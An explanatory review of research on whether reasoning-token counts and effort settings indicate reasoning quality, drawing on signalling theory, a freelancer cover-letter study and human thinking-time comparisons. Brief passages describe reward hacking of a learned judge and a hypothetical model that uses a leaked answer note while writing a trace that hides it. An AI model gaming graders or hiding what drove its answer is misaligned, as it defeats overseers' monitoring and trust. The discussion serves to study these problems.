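# Does Measured Reasoning Effort Signal Reasoning Quality in Language Models?

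## Reasoning tokens, effort settings and what "quality" can mean

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate text before it gives its answer. This text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, can run from a few lines to many pages. People can measure it by counting its words, calculating its price, sorting it into steps and dead ends, or examining the computation behind each word. They commonly read such measurements as signs of how hard the model worked on a problem. They are most tempted to also read them as signs of how good the reasoning was when they have to accept or reject an AI system's output and cannot check the answer directly.

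Most of the research on whether that reading is justified dates from 2025 and 2026, and its results seem to conflict. Much of the apparent conflict arises because researchers counted different things as effort and quality, and compared different sets of answers.

### How a trace comes about

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. This loop produces both the reasoning trace and the final answer. The markers around the trace only let the software find it and, if the company wishes, hide it. Raschka points out in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* that they don't make the model more capable.

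Writing things down helps because each run of the model passes through a fixed number of layers. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, describe reasoning as a search in which both the next step and the moment to stop depend on what has turned up so far. A single run can't carry out a search of unknown length, but written steps get around this because later runs can read the partial results of earlier ones. In an example from Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, a model asked for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 writes 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147, then 462 = 3 × 147 + 21, then 147 = 7 × 21, and answers 21. Each line uses a remainder from the line before. In an idealised mathematical setting, a model that may write a given number of tokens can carry out any computation with that number of steps. This is an upper limit on what a long trace could achieve,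 and a model can also fill a long trace with tokens that do nothing.

In *The Reasoning Tax*, Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026) trace the belief that more reasoning means better reasoning to chain-of-thought prompting. Wei and colleagues reported in 2022 that models solve multi-step problems much better when a prompt draws out intermediate steps. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to produce long reasoning traces without such prompting, with large gains in mathematics and coding.

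The Chinese company DeepSeek then published its training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its first-stage model, R1-Zero, learned by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The reward had two parts, one for a correct final answer and one for putting the trace between the right markers. DeepSeek checked these with simple rules, such as matching a mathematical answer or running the code. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey of the field, DeepSeek avoided using a neural network as the judge because a model in training can learn to exploit such a judge's flaws (reward hacking).

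*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a competition mathematics exam, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. The model's average response grew longer over the same run, and it began to revisit earlier steps, often after words like "wait" or "alternatively". *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) treats these words as markers of reconsideration.

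Training changed the whole model while the responses grew, so the two rising curves cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of everything else the model learned, and they don't prove that longer responses caused the higher accuracy. The reward also didn't depend on what the trace contained, so a trace full of irrelevant or misleading steps earned as much as a sound one if the final answer was correct. R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and mixed languages. To make the final R1 model readable, DeepSeek needed further training stages, with example traces in a conversational style and a reward for keeping to one language.

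### Effort settings and hidden tokens

Early reasoning models wrote at length about everything. Current ones have an effort setting that lets a user or developer ask for more or less reasoning. OpenAI offers up to seven levels, from "none" to "max", though a given model may not support them all. For example, its newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, doesn't accept "none".

Developers can train a model to follow an effort setting by adding a length penalty to the reward, so that longer traces score lower. Raschka describes how Thinking Machines Lab did this for its model Inkling. Each training prompt stated an effort level e between 0 and 1, and the reward subtracted a penalty λ(e) for every token written. The penalty was larger at lower effort levels, so the model learned to write less when the stated effort was lower. The lab has not published the exact formula. DeepSeek trained separate versions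 of its V4 model for different modes, each with its own length penalty, and then merged them into one. Developers can also fine-tune a model on example answers of the desired length. OpenAI has not disclosed its method.

An effort setting is a request, and the amount of reasoning that follows can differ from it. Anthropic calls effort "soft guidance", unlike the strict limit a developer can place on total tokens, and its *Steering thinking* adds that no level guarantees a reasoning trace on a given request. OpenAI's models use fewer tokens on simple tasks at every effort level. According to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, requests for "low" effort on the larger V4 model ran at "high", though the company planned to change this in August 2026. In one Grok model, the effort parameter sets whether 4 or 16 copies of the model work together, not how deeply it reasons, according to SpaceXSI's *Reasoning*.

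As of late 2026, most of the large American providers charge for reasoning that the customer cannot read. OpenAI bills reasoning tokens as output, at anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands per response, and returns at most a summary, only on request. Anthropic never returns the raw trace either. Its newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2, return no reasoning text by default, and a developer who requests some gets a summary written by a different model. Anthropic charges for the full trace either way. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes the same arrangement for its models up to Gemini 3.8, and includes a sample response with 171 answer tokens and 297 hidden reasoning tokens. SpaceXSI encrypts the reasoning, bills for it, and provides summaries for Grok 4.7. DeepSeek, by contrast, returns the chain of thought, and Mistral returns the full reasoning text on its own models at high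 effort.

An outsider using one of the closed models therefore has a token count, a bill and perhaps a summary of the reasoning. The provider supplies the count, and how far to trust it is a separate problem.

### What people measure as effort

An effort proxy is anything measurable that stands in for how hard a model reasoned. Token count is the most common, because providers report it with each response. It is a rough unit, though, since different models split text into tokens differently. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) therefore measured trace length in characters when they compared ten models in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*.

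Money is a closely related proxy, but it also depends on prices. Wani and colleagues, who work for the hardware company Lenovo, define a "reasoning cost share" as the fraction of the total bill spent on the trace. The same trace costs different amounts through a provider's service and on a company's own machines, so a high bill may reflect a high price per token rather than more reasoning. Money is still the closest proxy to the economic idea of a costly signal, which stays informative because faking it is not worthwhile.

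Structure is harder to measure. Feng and colleagues used one language model to label each chunk of a trace as progress or review, which includes rereading, checking and backtracking. They used another to turn the trace into a diagram of steps, with abandoned attempts marked. From the diagram they computed the failed-step fraction, the share of all steps that were abandoned. Two traces of equal length can differ greatly on this measure if one leads straight to the answer and half of the other is an abandoned approach. The labels are a model's judgements. On a sample that the researchers labelled by hand, the model's progress and review labels matched theirs 90% of the time.

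Researchers can also estimate how much computation went into each token, for instance by finding the layer at which the model's prediction settles. This is the closest measure to literal effort, since padding a trace with easy words need not make any single word harder to produce. But it requires access to the model's internals, and the structural measures require the full trace, so outsiders studying closed models can use only the crude proxies.

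### Correctness, faithfulness and monitorability

"Good reasoning" can mean correctness, faithfulness or monitorability. Correctness means that the final answer is right by some outside standard. Faithfulness means that the trace reflects what actually determined the answer. Monitorability means that an observer reading the model's output can detect a given property of its behaviour, such as cheating.

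Suppose a model is given a chemistry question with four options, along with a grader's note, left in the file by mistake, that gives the answer as B. The model answers B, which is right. When an experimenter changes the note to C and runs the question again, the model answers C, so the note determined the answer. If the original trace was a page of tidy chemistry ending in B, with no mention of the note, then the answer was correct but the trace was unfaithful, and someone watching for the use of leaked answers would have found nothing. If the chemistry in the trace had led to D and the model had still answered B, the trace would have been no more faithful, but an attentive reader would have had good reason to be suspicious. In the rerun, the trace might include the line "the file gives C, so the answer is C". That answer is wrong, but the trace is faithful, and anyone who can read it can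 see that the model used the note. If the provider returns only a summary that omits that line, the trace is just as faithful, but outsiders can no longer monitor it.

Nwadike and colleagues argue that correctness alone is an inadequate test of reasoning, and that evaluators should also score the faithfulness of traces and the validity of the steps. One of their examples is a question from a popular benchmark that asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. A model that has seen the definition can recall "appeal to ignorance" without reasoning. But correctness is by far the easiest of the three to check, and most studies of reasoning effort measure only that. Evidence that long traces correlate with correct answers would not show that long traces are faithful.

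### Three ways of comparing answers

Researchers relate effort to correctness in three ways. They compare long and short answers across many different questions, compare long and short answers to a single question asked repeatedly, or deliberately vary the effort and measure how accuracy changes. These methods can give very different results, as in the following invented example.

A model answers an easy question and a hard question 100 times each. Its answers vary by chance and are either 1,000 or 5,000 tokens long. Length doesn't affect accuracy, but the hard question gets long answers more often.

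| | 1,000 tokens | 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 72 of 80 right (90%) | 18 of 20 right (90%) |
| Hard question | 8 of 20 right (40%) | 32 of 80 right (40%) |
| Both together | 80 of 100 right (80%) | 50 of 100 right (50%) |

Long answers do 30 percentage points worse than short ones in the pooled row, but exactly as well within each question. If the developer forced every answer to 5,000 tokens, the model would still get 130 of 200 right, or 65%. Difficulty is a confounder because it makes answers both longer and more likely to be wrong, so length correlates with error without causing it. This confounding can even hide a benefit of length. If long answers were right 95% of the time on the easy question and 50% on the hard one, they would be more accurate than short answers on both, yet pooled accuracy would still be 80% for short answers and 59% for long ones.

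Real data show similar patterns. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) found that traces on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems grew longer as the problems got harder, and that wrong answers tended to have longer traces. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted DeepSeek-R1's answers to the same problems into ten groups by length. Accuracy was 93.3% in the third and fourth groups and 44.4% in the longest. For another model, Qwen3-30B-Thinking, accuracy in the longest group was still 84.4%, a few points below its best. One possible reason is that Qwen3 also solved most of the hard problems, so having more of them among the long answers lowered accuracy less.

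The pooled figure is useful to someone who receives one answer to an unfamiliar question from the mix in the table. They would be right to trust a short answer more than a long one, because a long answer probably means the question was hard. If they already knew how hard the question was, the length would add nothing, and if the mix of questions changed, a cut-off based on the old mix would mislead them.

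*The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), which covers several languages, gives an extreme example of a correlation that appears in pooled data but not within groups. It tested whether models depend more on their written reasoning when they are less confident. The correlation was −0.97 across language averages, close to a perfect inverse relationship, but −0.01 among individual answers within a language. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, in which a trend across groups vanishes or reverses inside each group.

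Comparing repeated answers to the same question controls for its difficulty. Feng and colleagues generated 16 traces for each question and subtracted the question's average from every measurement, so a trace counted as long only if it was long for that question. They dropped questions that the model always or never got right, because those questions provide no information about how good attempts differ from bad ones. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that length mattered mainly on questions that the model could solve some of the time.

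Even on the same question, one attempt can go worse than another, and a model that starts badly may write more because it is stuck. In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026) tried to remove this effect by pairing a shorter and a longer answer to the same question that followed the same plan. In the raw samples of one small model, length and accuracy had a correlation of −0.252. When the plan was the same, the longer answers of thirteen independently trained reasoning models were right only half a percentage point less often than the shorter ones.

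Changing the effort setting while keeping the questions the same is the most direct test of cause and effect, because the experimenter controls the effort instead of leaving it to vary with the difficulty of the problem. It is the right comparison for deciding whether extra reasoning is worth using. But the setting may change the model's approach as well as the length of its trace, so a gain at "high" does not show that the additional tokens produced it. The gain also does not show that a long trace is a good sign, because at any one setting the longest traces may still come from the questions that are hardest for the model.

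## Freelancers' cover letters and the theory of costly signals

Effort and quality can be linked in one set of answers, but the link can disappear once people act on it. If readers accept long answers more readily, whoever supplies the answers has a reason to make them long, whether or not they are good. Employers have a similar problem with job applicants, and economists worked out in the 1970s when an applicant's effort is worth trusting. A large study of freelancers' cover letters has since examined what happens to that trust when a language model can write the letters.

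### Spence's job market

An employer usually can't tell how productive applicants will be until some time after hiring them. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked what an employer can learn beforehand from applicants' choices, such as getting an education.

His model has two groups of workers, those worth 1 to the employer and those worth 2. Anyone can acquire any amount of education, y, which does nothing for their productivity. This costs a low-productivity worker y and a high-productivity worker y/2, counting time and unpleasantness as well as money. The employer sees each worker's education but not their group.

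Suppose the employer believes that everyone with at least y* of education is worth 2 and everyone else is worth 1, and sets wages to match. Education short of y* or beyond it doesn't raise a worker's wage, so each worker gets either none or exactly y*. Any worker takes home 1 without education. With y*, a low-productivity worker takes home 2 − y*, which is less than 1 if y* is above 1, while a high-productivity worker takes home 2 − y*/2, which is more than 1 if y* is below 2. For any threshold between 1 and 2, therefore, only high-productivity workers get the education. At 1.5, for example, it would leave a low-productivity worker with 0.5 and a high-productivity worker with 1.25. The new hires turn out as the employer expected, so the employer has no reason to change the rule. Economists call this a separating equilibrium.

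In general, let g be what a sender gains from being believed, and let c_L and c_H be what the signal costs low- and high-quality senders. The signal separates them if

c_H < g < c_L.

For a signal to be reliable, sending it must cost a low-quality sender more than the gain, g, and a high-quality sender less than g. In Spence's example, g is 1, the difference between the two wages.

The total spent on the signal matters much less than this gap. A threshold of 1.9 sorts workers no better than one of 1.1 and costs the better workers more. Signaling can even leave both groups worse off. If half the workers belong to each group, an employer who ignored education would pay them all 1.5, which is more than either group has left after the cost of education when education works as a signal.

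If education cost both groups y, no threshold would separate them, because everyone would meet a threshold below 1 and nobody would meet one above it. Spence also found stable states in which all workers get the same education because the employer would assume that anyone without it has low productivity. The degree is then a real requirement for the job but conveys no information about productivity.

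A difference in costs isn't always enough, either. If education came only in blocks of one or three units, one unit wouldn't deter the less productive workers, and three would deter the more productive ones as well.

There is one exception to the rule that a signal can't distinguish between senders when its cost is the same for both. Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2025) point out in *Undermining Mental Proof* that the senders may still behave differently if one has more to gain from being believed. A long, carefully considered apology may take two people the same trouble, but only the one who wants the friendship to last will find it worthwhile.

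Wojtowicz and DeDeo also consider what happens when AI makes a signal less costly. The signal stops working if AI brings everyone's cost down to the same level, but some difference in cost remains if AI halves everyone's cost. In Spence's example, halving both costs moves the range of working thresholds from between 1 and 2 to between 2 and 4. If an employer kept the old threshold of 1.5, every applicant would meet it.

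### Waste and the cost of cheating

Biologists came to the same problem through animals such as the peacock, whose train seems to make survival harder. In 1975 Amotz Zahavi proposed that peahens can trust the train for that reason, since only a strong male could survive with it. He called this the handicap principle, and later argued that signals have to be wasteful to be reliable. The idea was heavily criticized until 1990, when Alan Grafen published a mathematical model that he said vindicated it. In Grafen's model, males know their own quality and choose how much to advertise, and additional advertising harms a poor-quality male more than a good one. Better males therefore advertise more, and females judge them correctly.

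Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, accept that this reasoning works but deny that it supports Zahavi's principle. They call Grafen's model virtually identical to Spence's, in which the difference in costs keeps the signal honest. The model does not require males to waste resources, and natural selection should favour males who put no more into display than they gain from it. Zahavi suggested a similar idea in a short 1977 letter, but he and most later biologists treated it as another version of the handicap principle.

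The two ideas make different predictions about signals that cost an honest sender nothing. If waste creates honesty, such signals should be unreliable whenever the sender has a reason to lie. But Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom showed in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* (2001) that standard models of signalling, including Grafen's, also have honest equilibria with free signals. Honesty in these equilibria depends on the cost a cheat would face, and if that cost is high enough, nobody cheats and nobody incurs it. For example, in an earlier model by Magnus Enquist, which Penn and Számadó describe, two animals want the same food, and each can give a free display that means "strong" or "weak". A weak animal that pretends to be strong will scare off other weak ones, but it risks a fight with a strong one. If the expected injury outweighs the food it would gain, a weak animal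 does better to display honestly.

*Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) tested the two ideas on 196 students in Budapest. In each round, a computer randomly made each sender high or low quality, and the sender chose one of two symbols to show a receiver. Every sender wanted the receiver to hand over a prize worth 1,200 forints. The receiver earned money by giving it to a high-quality sender or refusing a low-quality one. The researchers varied whether high-quality senders paid 100 forints for the "strong" symbol, got it free, or received 100 forints for using it. Separately, they varied how much more the strong symbol cost than the other one.

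| Additional cost of the strong symbol | Receivers' correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None for either type | 48.2% |
| 1,500 forints for both types | 51.8% |
| 1,500 for low quality, 200 for high quality | 58.1% |

Only the last figure differs significantly from guessing. The receivers' accuracy did not differ significantly according to whether high-quality senders paid for the strong symbol or earned money from it. The result favours Spence's condition over waste, although 58.1% is far from reliable. When the costs differed, only about 65% of high-quality senders used the strong symbol even in the final rounds, while more than 90% of low-quality senders avoided it.

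Partial honesty of this kind may be the normal outcome. In *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, Kane and Zollman (2015) simulated the evolution of signals in a standard biological model and found that partly honest signalling was far more likely to emerge than handicap signalling.

### Indices, checks and cheap talk

Some signals are trustworthy because of a physical constraint rather than their cost. A large toad's anatomy gives it a deep call that a small toad can't produce. Biologists use "index" for a signal that is physically tied to the quality it indicates, whereas Spence used the word for any attribute an applicant can't change, such as age, even if it has nothing to do with productivity. Calling a signal an index in the biological sense requires evidence of the physical constraint, and Penn and Számadó recommend calling it only a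 "putative" index until someone has found the constraint.

Checking and punishment can also keep a signal honest. Claiming to have fixed a program takes a contractor no effort, but the client can run the program to check. Suppose a false claim earns the contractor 100, the client checks one job in ten, and a contractor who fails the check loses the payment and owes a penalty. Lying then earns 90 on average before the penalty, so the penalty must exceed 900 to make lying unprofitable. An honest contractor never owes it. Wojtowicz and DeDeo describe a related method from computer science, the proof of knowledge, in which people show that they know something by doing tasks that would be nearly impossible without that knowledge. Similarly, the examiner in an oral exam checks the student's answers and doesn't need to know how long the student studied.

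Economists use "cheap talk" for messages that have no direct effect on anyone's payoff. Számadó and colleagues cite a 1982 model by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel in which cheap talk can still be informative if the sender and receiver want similar things. Two friends trying to find each other in a crowded station can believe each other's messages because neither gains by lying. A salesperson's praise for a product deserves less trust because the salesperson may gain by exaggerating.

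### Cover letters before and after language models

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied Freelancer.com, a website where employers post short jobs and workers apply with a price and a brief letter. In this market, they could see both the signal and the effort behind it. They analysed about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and the 2.7 million applications for those jobs.

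The researchers measured effort as the time between a worker's first click on the job post and the application. This averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The measure is crude because a worker may open a post and do something else. Also, only 70% of applications had a usable time. The researchers dropped times under 4 seconds or over 12 minutes.

They had a language model grade each letter on nine criteria. Five concerned how well the letter fitted the particular job, such as whether the worker had read the details and understood the goal. The other four covered general points such as relevant experience and clear English. The job-specific criteria counted double, and a letter scored zero on them if it was nearly a copy of another letter by the same worker. Total scores ran from 0 to 18. On a small sample that people also graded, the model's scores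 differed from a person's by no more than two people's scores differed from each other.

Before language models, workers who spent longer on their letters wrote better-fitted ones. A regression of the score on the logarithm of the time gave a coefficient of 0.87, so letters that took twice as long scored about 0.6 points higher on average. The coefficient was still 0.62 when comparing letters by the same worker, so a tendency for diligent workers to be better writers does not fully explain the pattern. An increase of one standard deviation in the score, about three points, improved a worker's chances with employers as much as asking for $26 less.

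Employers had good reason to value the letters. Among the workers they hired, each additional point on the letter's score went with a 1.7 percentage point higher chance of finishing the job with a five-star rating. Much of this association came from the effort behind the letter. Adding writing time to a regression that already included the worker's reputation, price and country reduced the coefficient on the score by 41%, and doubling the writing time was associated with a chance of success about 3.5 percentage points higher. Employers couldn't see the writing time, so they used the letter to estimate it. These figures cover only workers who got the job, and employers may have chosen some weak letter-writers for other strengths, which would make the letters look less informative than they were.

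In April 2023 the platform gave paying members a tool that wrote a cover letter from the job post and the worker's profile with one click. Employers couldn't see who had used it. By the spring of 2024, letters written with the tool scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for letters before ChatGPT. Among letters written with the tool, more effort went with lower scores, and the coefficient fell from 0.87 to −0.97. It was still negative, at −0.35, in comparisons of letters by the same worker. Possibly the tool's first draft already scored well, and editing made it fit the grading criteria less closely. Among letters written without the tool, effort and score still rose together, though some of those workers may have used other AI tools without the platform's knowledge.

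The effect reached the whole market because employers couldn't tell how a worker had produced a well-fitted letter. The score no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job well, even though scores varied more than before. The smaller size of the later sample, 1,659 hires instead of 8,185, doesn't explain the change, since even the top of the later estimate's margin of error was less than a third of the earlier estimate. Employers responded by giving the score less weight. They had valued an increase of one standard deviation as much as a $26 lower bid, and this fell to about $15.

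Writing time still predicted good work almost as strongly as before, but employers could no longer tell which workers had spent longer on their applications.

Readers don't always adjust like this. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, asked 647 people to judge the sender of an email in an imagined situation. Participants thought less of a sender they knew had used AI. But when told nothing about AI, they judged the sender as if a person had written every word, even though 46% of them had used AI to write messages in the previous two weeks. Employers on the platform, by contrast, had money at stake and could see how their hires turned out. Spence's model depends on that kind of feedback, because employers use it to discover that a rule has stopped working.

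Galdin and Silbert modeled the market before ChatGPT, then simulated the same market with letters that carried no information, to estimate how losing the signal affects hiring. Employers in the simulation had to rely on prices and on visible facts such as reputation and country, which explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. They hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. More able workers also tended to need higher pay to accept a job, which put them at a disadvantage once price mattered more. Average wages fell by 5%. Employers were slightly better off overall because the lower wages more than made up for the weaker workers.

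These percentages come from a simulation with no signalling, whereas real employers still gave the letters some weight in 2024. The model also assumes that writing effort is less burdensome for more able workers, and it uses the time each worker spent to help estimate their ability. Its results therefore aren't independent evidence that Spence's condition held. That evidence comes from the completed jobs, where effort predicted good work.

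### Spence's condition and reasoning tokens

Applying Spence's condition to reasoning tokens is an inference from the theory, because none of these studies deals with them. Suppose a contractor uses a language model to answer a client's questions. The client can't check the answers and accepts any that come with at least 20,000 reasoning tokens. Each accepted answer earns the contractor $5, and tokens cost $10 per million (both figures are invented). Reaching the threshold costs 20 cents, so the contractor profits even from wrong answers. To make wrong answers unprofitable, the client would have to demand more than 500,000 tokens, but then right answers would be unprofitable too. This is Spence's equal-cost case, because the price of a token doesn't depend on whether the answer is right.

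Wrong answers may even need fewer extra tokens of padding, because they tend to have longer traces to begin with on mixed sets of questions. If a right answer took 1,000 tokens and a wrong one took 15,000, the right answer would need 19,000 more to reach the client's 20,000-token threshold, and the wrong one only 5,000. The difference in costs would then be the reverse of the one Spence requires. For answers to the same question that follow the same plan, the small accuracy difference Wang and Reid found suggests the costs would be about equal.

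There is even less reason to trust token counts when the sender is the company that runs the model. Customers of the large closed models pay for hidden reasoning, so each additional token earns the provider money as long as its price exceeds the cost of producing it. This is like an employer paying applicants for each year of their education. The Budapest experiment suggests that a signal can stay informative even when honest senders profit from it, but only if cheats fare worse, and a provider earns the same from a token whether the answer is right or wrong. Customers also can't count the hidden tokens, so without an audit the reported number is close to cheap talk from a company that benefits from a higher count.

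Differences in what senders gain could still make a threshold work. If the client sometimes discovers mistakes later and refuses to pay, a wrong answer might earn the contractor $1 on average and a right one $5. Requiring 200,000 tokens, which cost $2, would then deter a contractor who knew the answer was wrong. But contractors often won't know, since a model can be confidently mistaken. The difference in gains also comes entirely from the client's later checks, so a larger penalty for mistakes would deter the same wrong answers without making honest contractors buy unnecessary tokens.

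A token count resembles an index in one respect. A trace of 50 tokens can't contain a written calculation of 500 steps, so an accurate count can rule out a long written calculation, though it can't confirm one because the tokens may be padding. A short trace also doesn't mean the answer is wrong, since the model may have remembered it or the question may have been easy.

The time freelancers spent writing their cover letters kept predicting good work after the letters themselves had stopped doing so. This gives only limited support for counting effort directly, because employers never saw the writing time and workers had no reason to fake it. If the platform had displayed the minutes next to each letter, workers could have inflated them by leaving the job post open. Token counts already appear on the customer's bill, so there may be a reason to inflate them too.

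That leaves training, where a length penalty makes each token lower the model's reward. The penalty is a real cost because it changes what the model learns to do. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and every 1,000 tokens subtract 0.01. Writing 10,000 more tokens then raises the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 10 percentage points. If training works as intended, the model will write those extra tokens on a question where they raise its chance from 20% to 50%, but not on one where they would raise it only from 95% to 97%. A long trace would then be a sign that writing more helps on that kind of question. It would also be a sign of a less reliable answer, since the long answer would be right 50% of the time and the short one 95%.

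This penalty is the same for right and wrong answers, so it doesn't create the difference that Spence's condition requires. A developer who has the correct answers during training could create one by penalizing tokens in wrong answers more heavily. The model might then learn to write less when it could detect that it was likely to be wrong. But the penalty applies only during training. Afterward, anyone can request a longer trace at the usual price per token, whether the answer is good or bad.

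## Token counts compared with human thinking time

If a model learns during training to write more where writing helps, its longest traces should come from the harder questions. To test this, researchers need a measure of difficulty that is independent of the model. Psychologists often use response time, because people generally take longer over harder problems.

### People and DeepSeek-R1 on seven tasks

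Andrea Gregor de Varda and colleagues compared token counts with human thinking time in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS) in November 2025. They gave people and DeepSeek-R1 the same problems, of seven kinds. Two were arithmetic, written in digits or in words. Three involved logic: syllogisms, judgments about whether statements are consistent, and relational problems, which require combining several comparisons to reach a new one. The other two were short vignettes that call for intuitive judgments about causes, and puzzles from the ARC challenge, in which the solver must infer a transformation from pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid.

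The researchers timed people to the millisecond. For the model, they counted reasoning tokens instead, because processing time depends more on the hardware than on the effort a model puts into a problem, as MIT News explains in *The cost of thinking*. Within each task, they checked whether the model produced longer traces on the problems that took people longer. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) gives the average correlation as 0.57. Across the seven tasks, the correlation between average time and average trace length was 0.97. Arithmetic took the least time and the fewest tokens, and ARC took the most of both.

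The 0.97 correlation is based on seven pairs of averages, and averaging removes most of the variation among individual problems. The within-task correlation of 0.57 is more relevant to someone judging a single answer. It means that human time accounts for about a third of the variation in trace length (0.57² ≈ 0.32). Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, cites lower correlations of 0.43 for syllogisms and 0.27 for relational reasoning. The latter leaves 93% of the variation unexplained.

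De Varda and colleagues found the same pattern in five other open-weight reasoning models. Their results support the claim that, on these tasks, models tend to produce longer traces for questions that people find harder. The results don't show whether answers with longer traces are better, because neither correlation compares right answers with wrong ones.

### Objections and replies

Three critical letters appeared in PNAS in 2026, and de Varda and colleagues replied to each.

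Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) argued in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* that if the model's tokens worked like human thinking, changing their number should change its performance. They ran gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on six of the tasks, with settings from no trace to high effort. Accuracy barely changed on five of them. On 12 simple sums, people took longer when the numbers had two digits instead of one, but the model wrote about the same amount for both. Models also wrote lengthy traces for problems as trivial as "2 + 2".

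Han-yu Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reports that the reply included evidence from 33 tasks and the point that effort substantially changes accuracy on ARC. Hu and Wang also adopt the reply's description of "2 + 2" as a floor effect, meaning that length rises with complexity but the differences hardly show among trivial problems.

The accuracy result suggests that gpt-oss-120b didn't need its trace for most of these tasks, which is a good reason to doubt that trace length measures necessary work. The correlation with difficulty can still hold, because a model could write more on harder questions even if it would have answered them correctly without a trace. Vankov and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned how long a solution to a given kind of problem usually is, since training data pair harder problems with longer worked solutions.

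Imitation doesn't seem to fully explain the match, though. In earlier work that Hu and Wang describe, researchers fine-tuned smaller models on the traces of a larger reasoning model. The smaller models learned to write long traces, but their average correlation with human times was only 0.34, compared with 0.64 for models trained with reinforcement learning. If copying the lengths of worked solutions were enough, the smaller models should have matched human times more closely.

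Marin Dujmović objected in a letter that two systems can behave alike without working alike, and compared them to a bird and a car. One possible illustration is that both take longer to make longer journeys, but an engineer who studied the car would learn little about wings. De Varda and colleagues replied that they weren't claiming a shared mechanism. They regard the match as an empirical regularity that still needs an explanation.

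Yueqing Hu suggested in a letter that traces may be "performative scaffolding", text that helps the model produce its later tokens without representing the computation behind them. The reply was that a trace's length can predict human thinking time even if the trace isn't faithful, just as people's accounts of their own thinking needn't be accurate. De Varda had already told MIT News that traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the final answer is correct. Both sides therefore accept that the match with human times isn't evidence that traces are faithful.

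### Does the match depend on the effort setting?

Hu then worked with Tianhong Wang on a further experiment. Hu and Wang ran two sizes of gpt-oss at low, medium and high effort on six of the seven tasks, leaving out ARC. For each model, task and setting they calculated

r = Corr(log C, log RT),

where C is the number of reasoning tokens for a problem and RT is the human response time. The average match was almost identical at the three settings (0.570, 0.567 and 0.562, on a transformed scale). The correlation between task averages was also steady, at about 0.89.

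The unchanged match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the effort setting barely changed the length of the traces. On arithmetic, traces at high effort were about as long as those at low effort. Hu and Wang acknowledge in their methods that an unchanged match is uninformative if the manipulation fails, but they still interpret the small change as a sign that the setting only caps length and that training has already fixed how the model divides its tokens among problems. They didn't test this against the simpler possibility that the tasks were too easy for the setting to matter. Their statistical test was also inconclusive. The data were about 2.4 times as likely if the setting had no effect on the match as if it had one, which is below the conventional threshold of 3.

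An effort setting could change trace length a great deal and leave r the same. If high effort doubled the length of every trace, each value of log C would rise by log 2, and adding a constant to every value doesn't affect a correlation. Trace length would still rank the questions by difficulty just as well, but a reader who took 5,000 tokens as the sign of a hard question would now mistake many easy questions for hard ones.

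The study's arithmetic problems better address the point about one- and two-digit sums. Hu and Wang compared easier and harder versions in four ways: addition against subtraction, sums without carrying against sums with it, two numbers against three, and one digit against two. The models used more tokens on the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons. The 48 consist of 16 comparisons, each made at three settings that produced similar traces, so they are far from independent. Some of the differences may also be trivial, since copying out three numbers takes more tokens than copying out two. Carrying is more informative because it makes a sum harder without making it longer. When the numbers were written as digits, people were significantly slower at sums with carrying, and the larger model wrote significantly more tokens for them at all three settings. People were not significantly slower when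 the numbers were written in words.

### Solved and failed attempts at the same puzzle

All of these correlations compare one question with another. Wang used data released by de Varda and colleagues to ask whether people and models spend longer on attempts they get right or attempts they get wrong. He measured the difference with Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the individual values. A positive d means wrong attempts were longer. He calculated d separately for people and for each model, so he did not need to convert seconds into tokens.

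| Task | d for reasoning models | d for people | Longer model traces on the same question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC puzzles | 1.47 to 3.13 | −0.10 | Wrong attempts |
| Intuitive vignettes | 0.59 to 1.42 | 0.07 | Wrong attempts |
| Relational reasoning | 0.82 to 1.96 | −0.31 | Right attempts |

The models' figures are striking, since 0.8 already counts as a large effect by the usual standards. But d pools all the questions in a task, so much of the difference reflects how hard the puzzles were. The four models behind the ARC range failed between 80% and 95% of the puzzles in the analysis. Across all the ARC puzzles, the typical failed trace was about 2.2 times as long as the typical successful one. When Wang compared attempts at the same puzzle, the typical failed trace was only about 26% longer.

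People showed the opposite pattern. On the same ARC puzzle, their failed attempts were about 21% shorter than their successful attempts. This difference is barely visible in d because people also spend longer on puzzles they are more likely to fail, and the two effects nearly cancel out.

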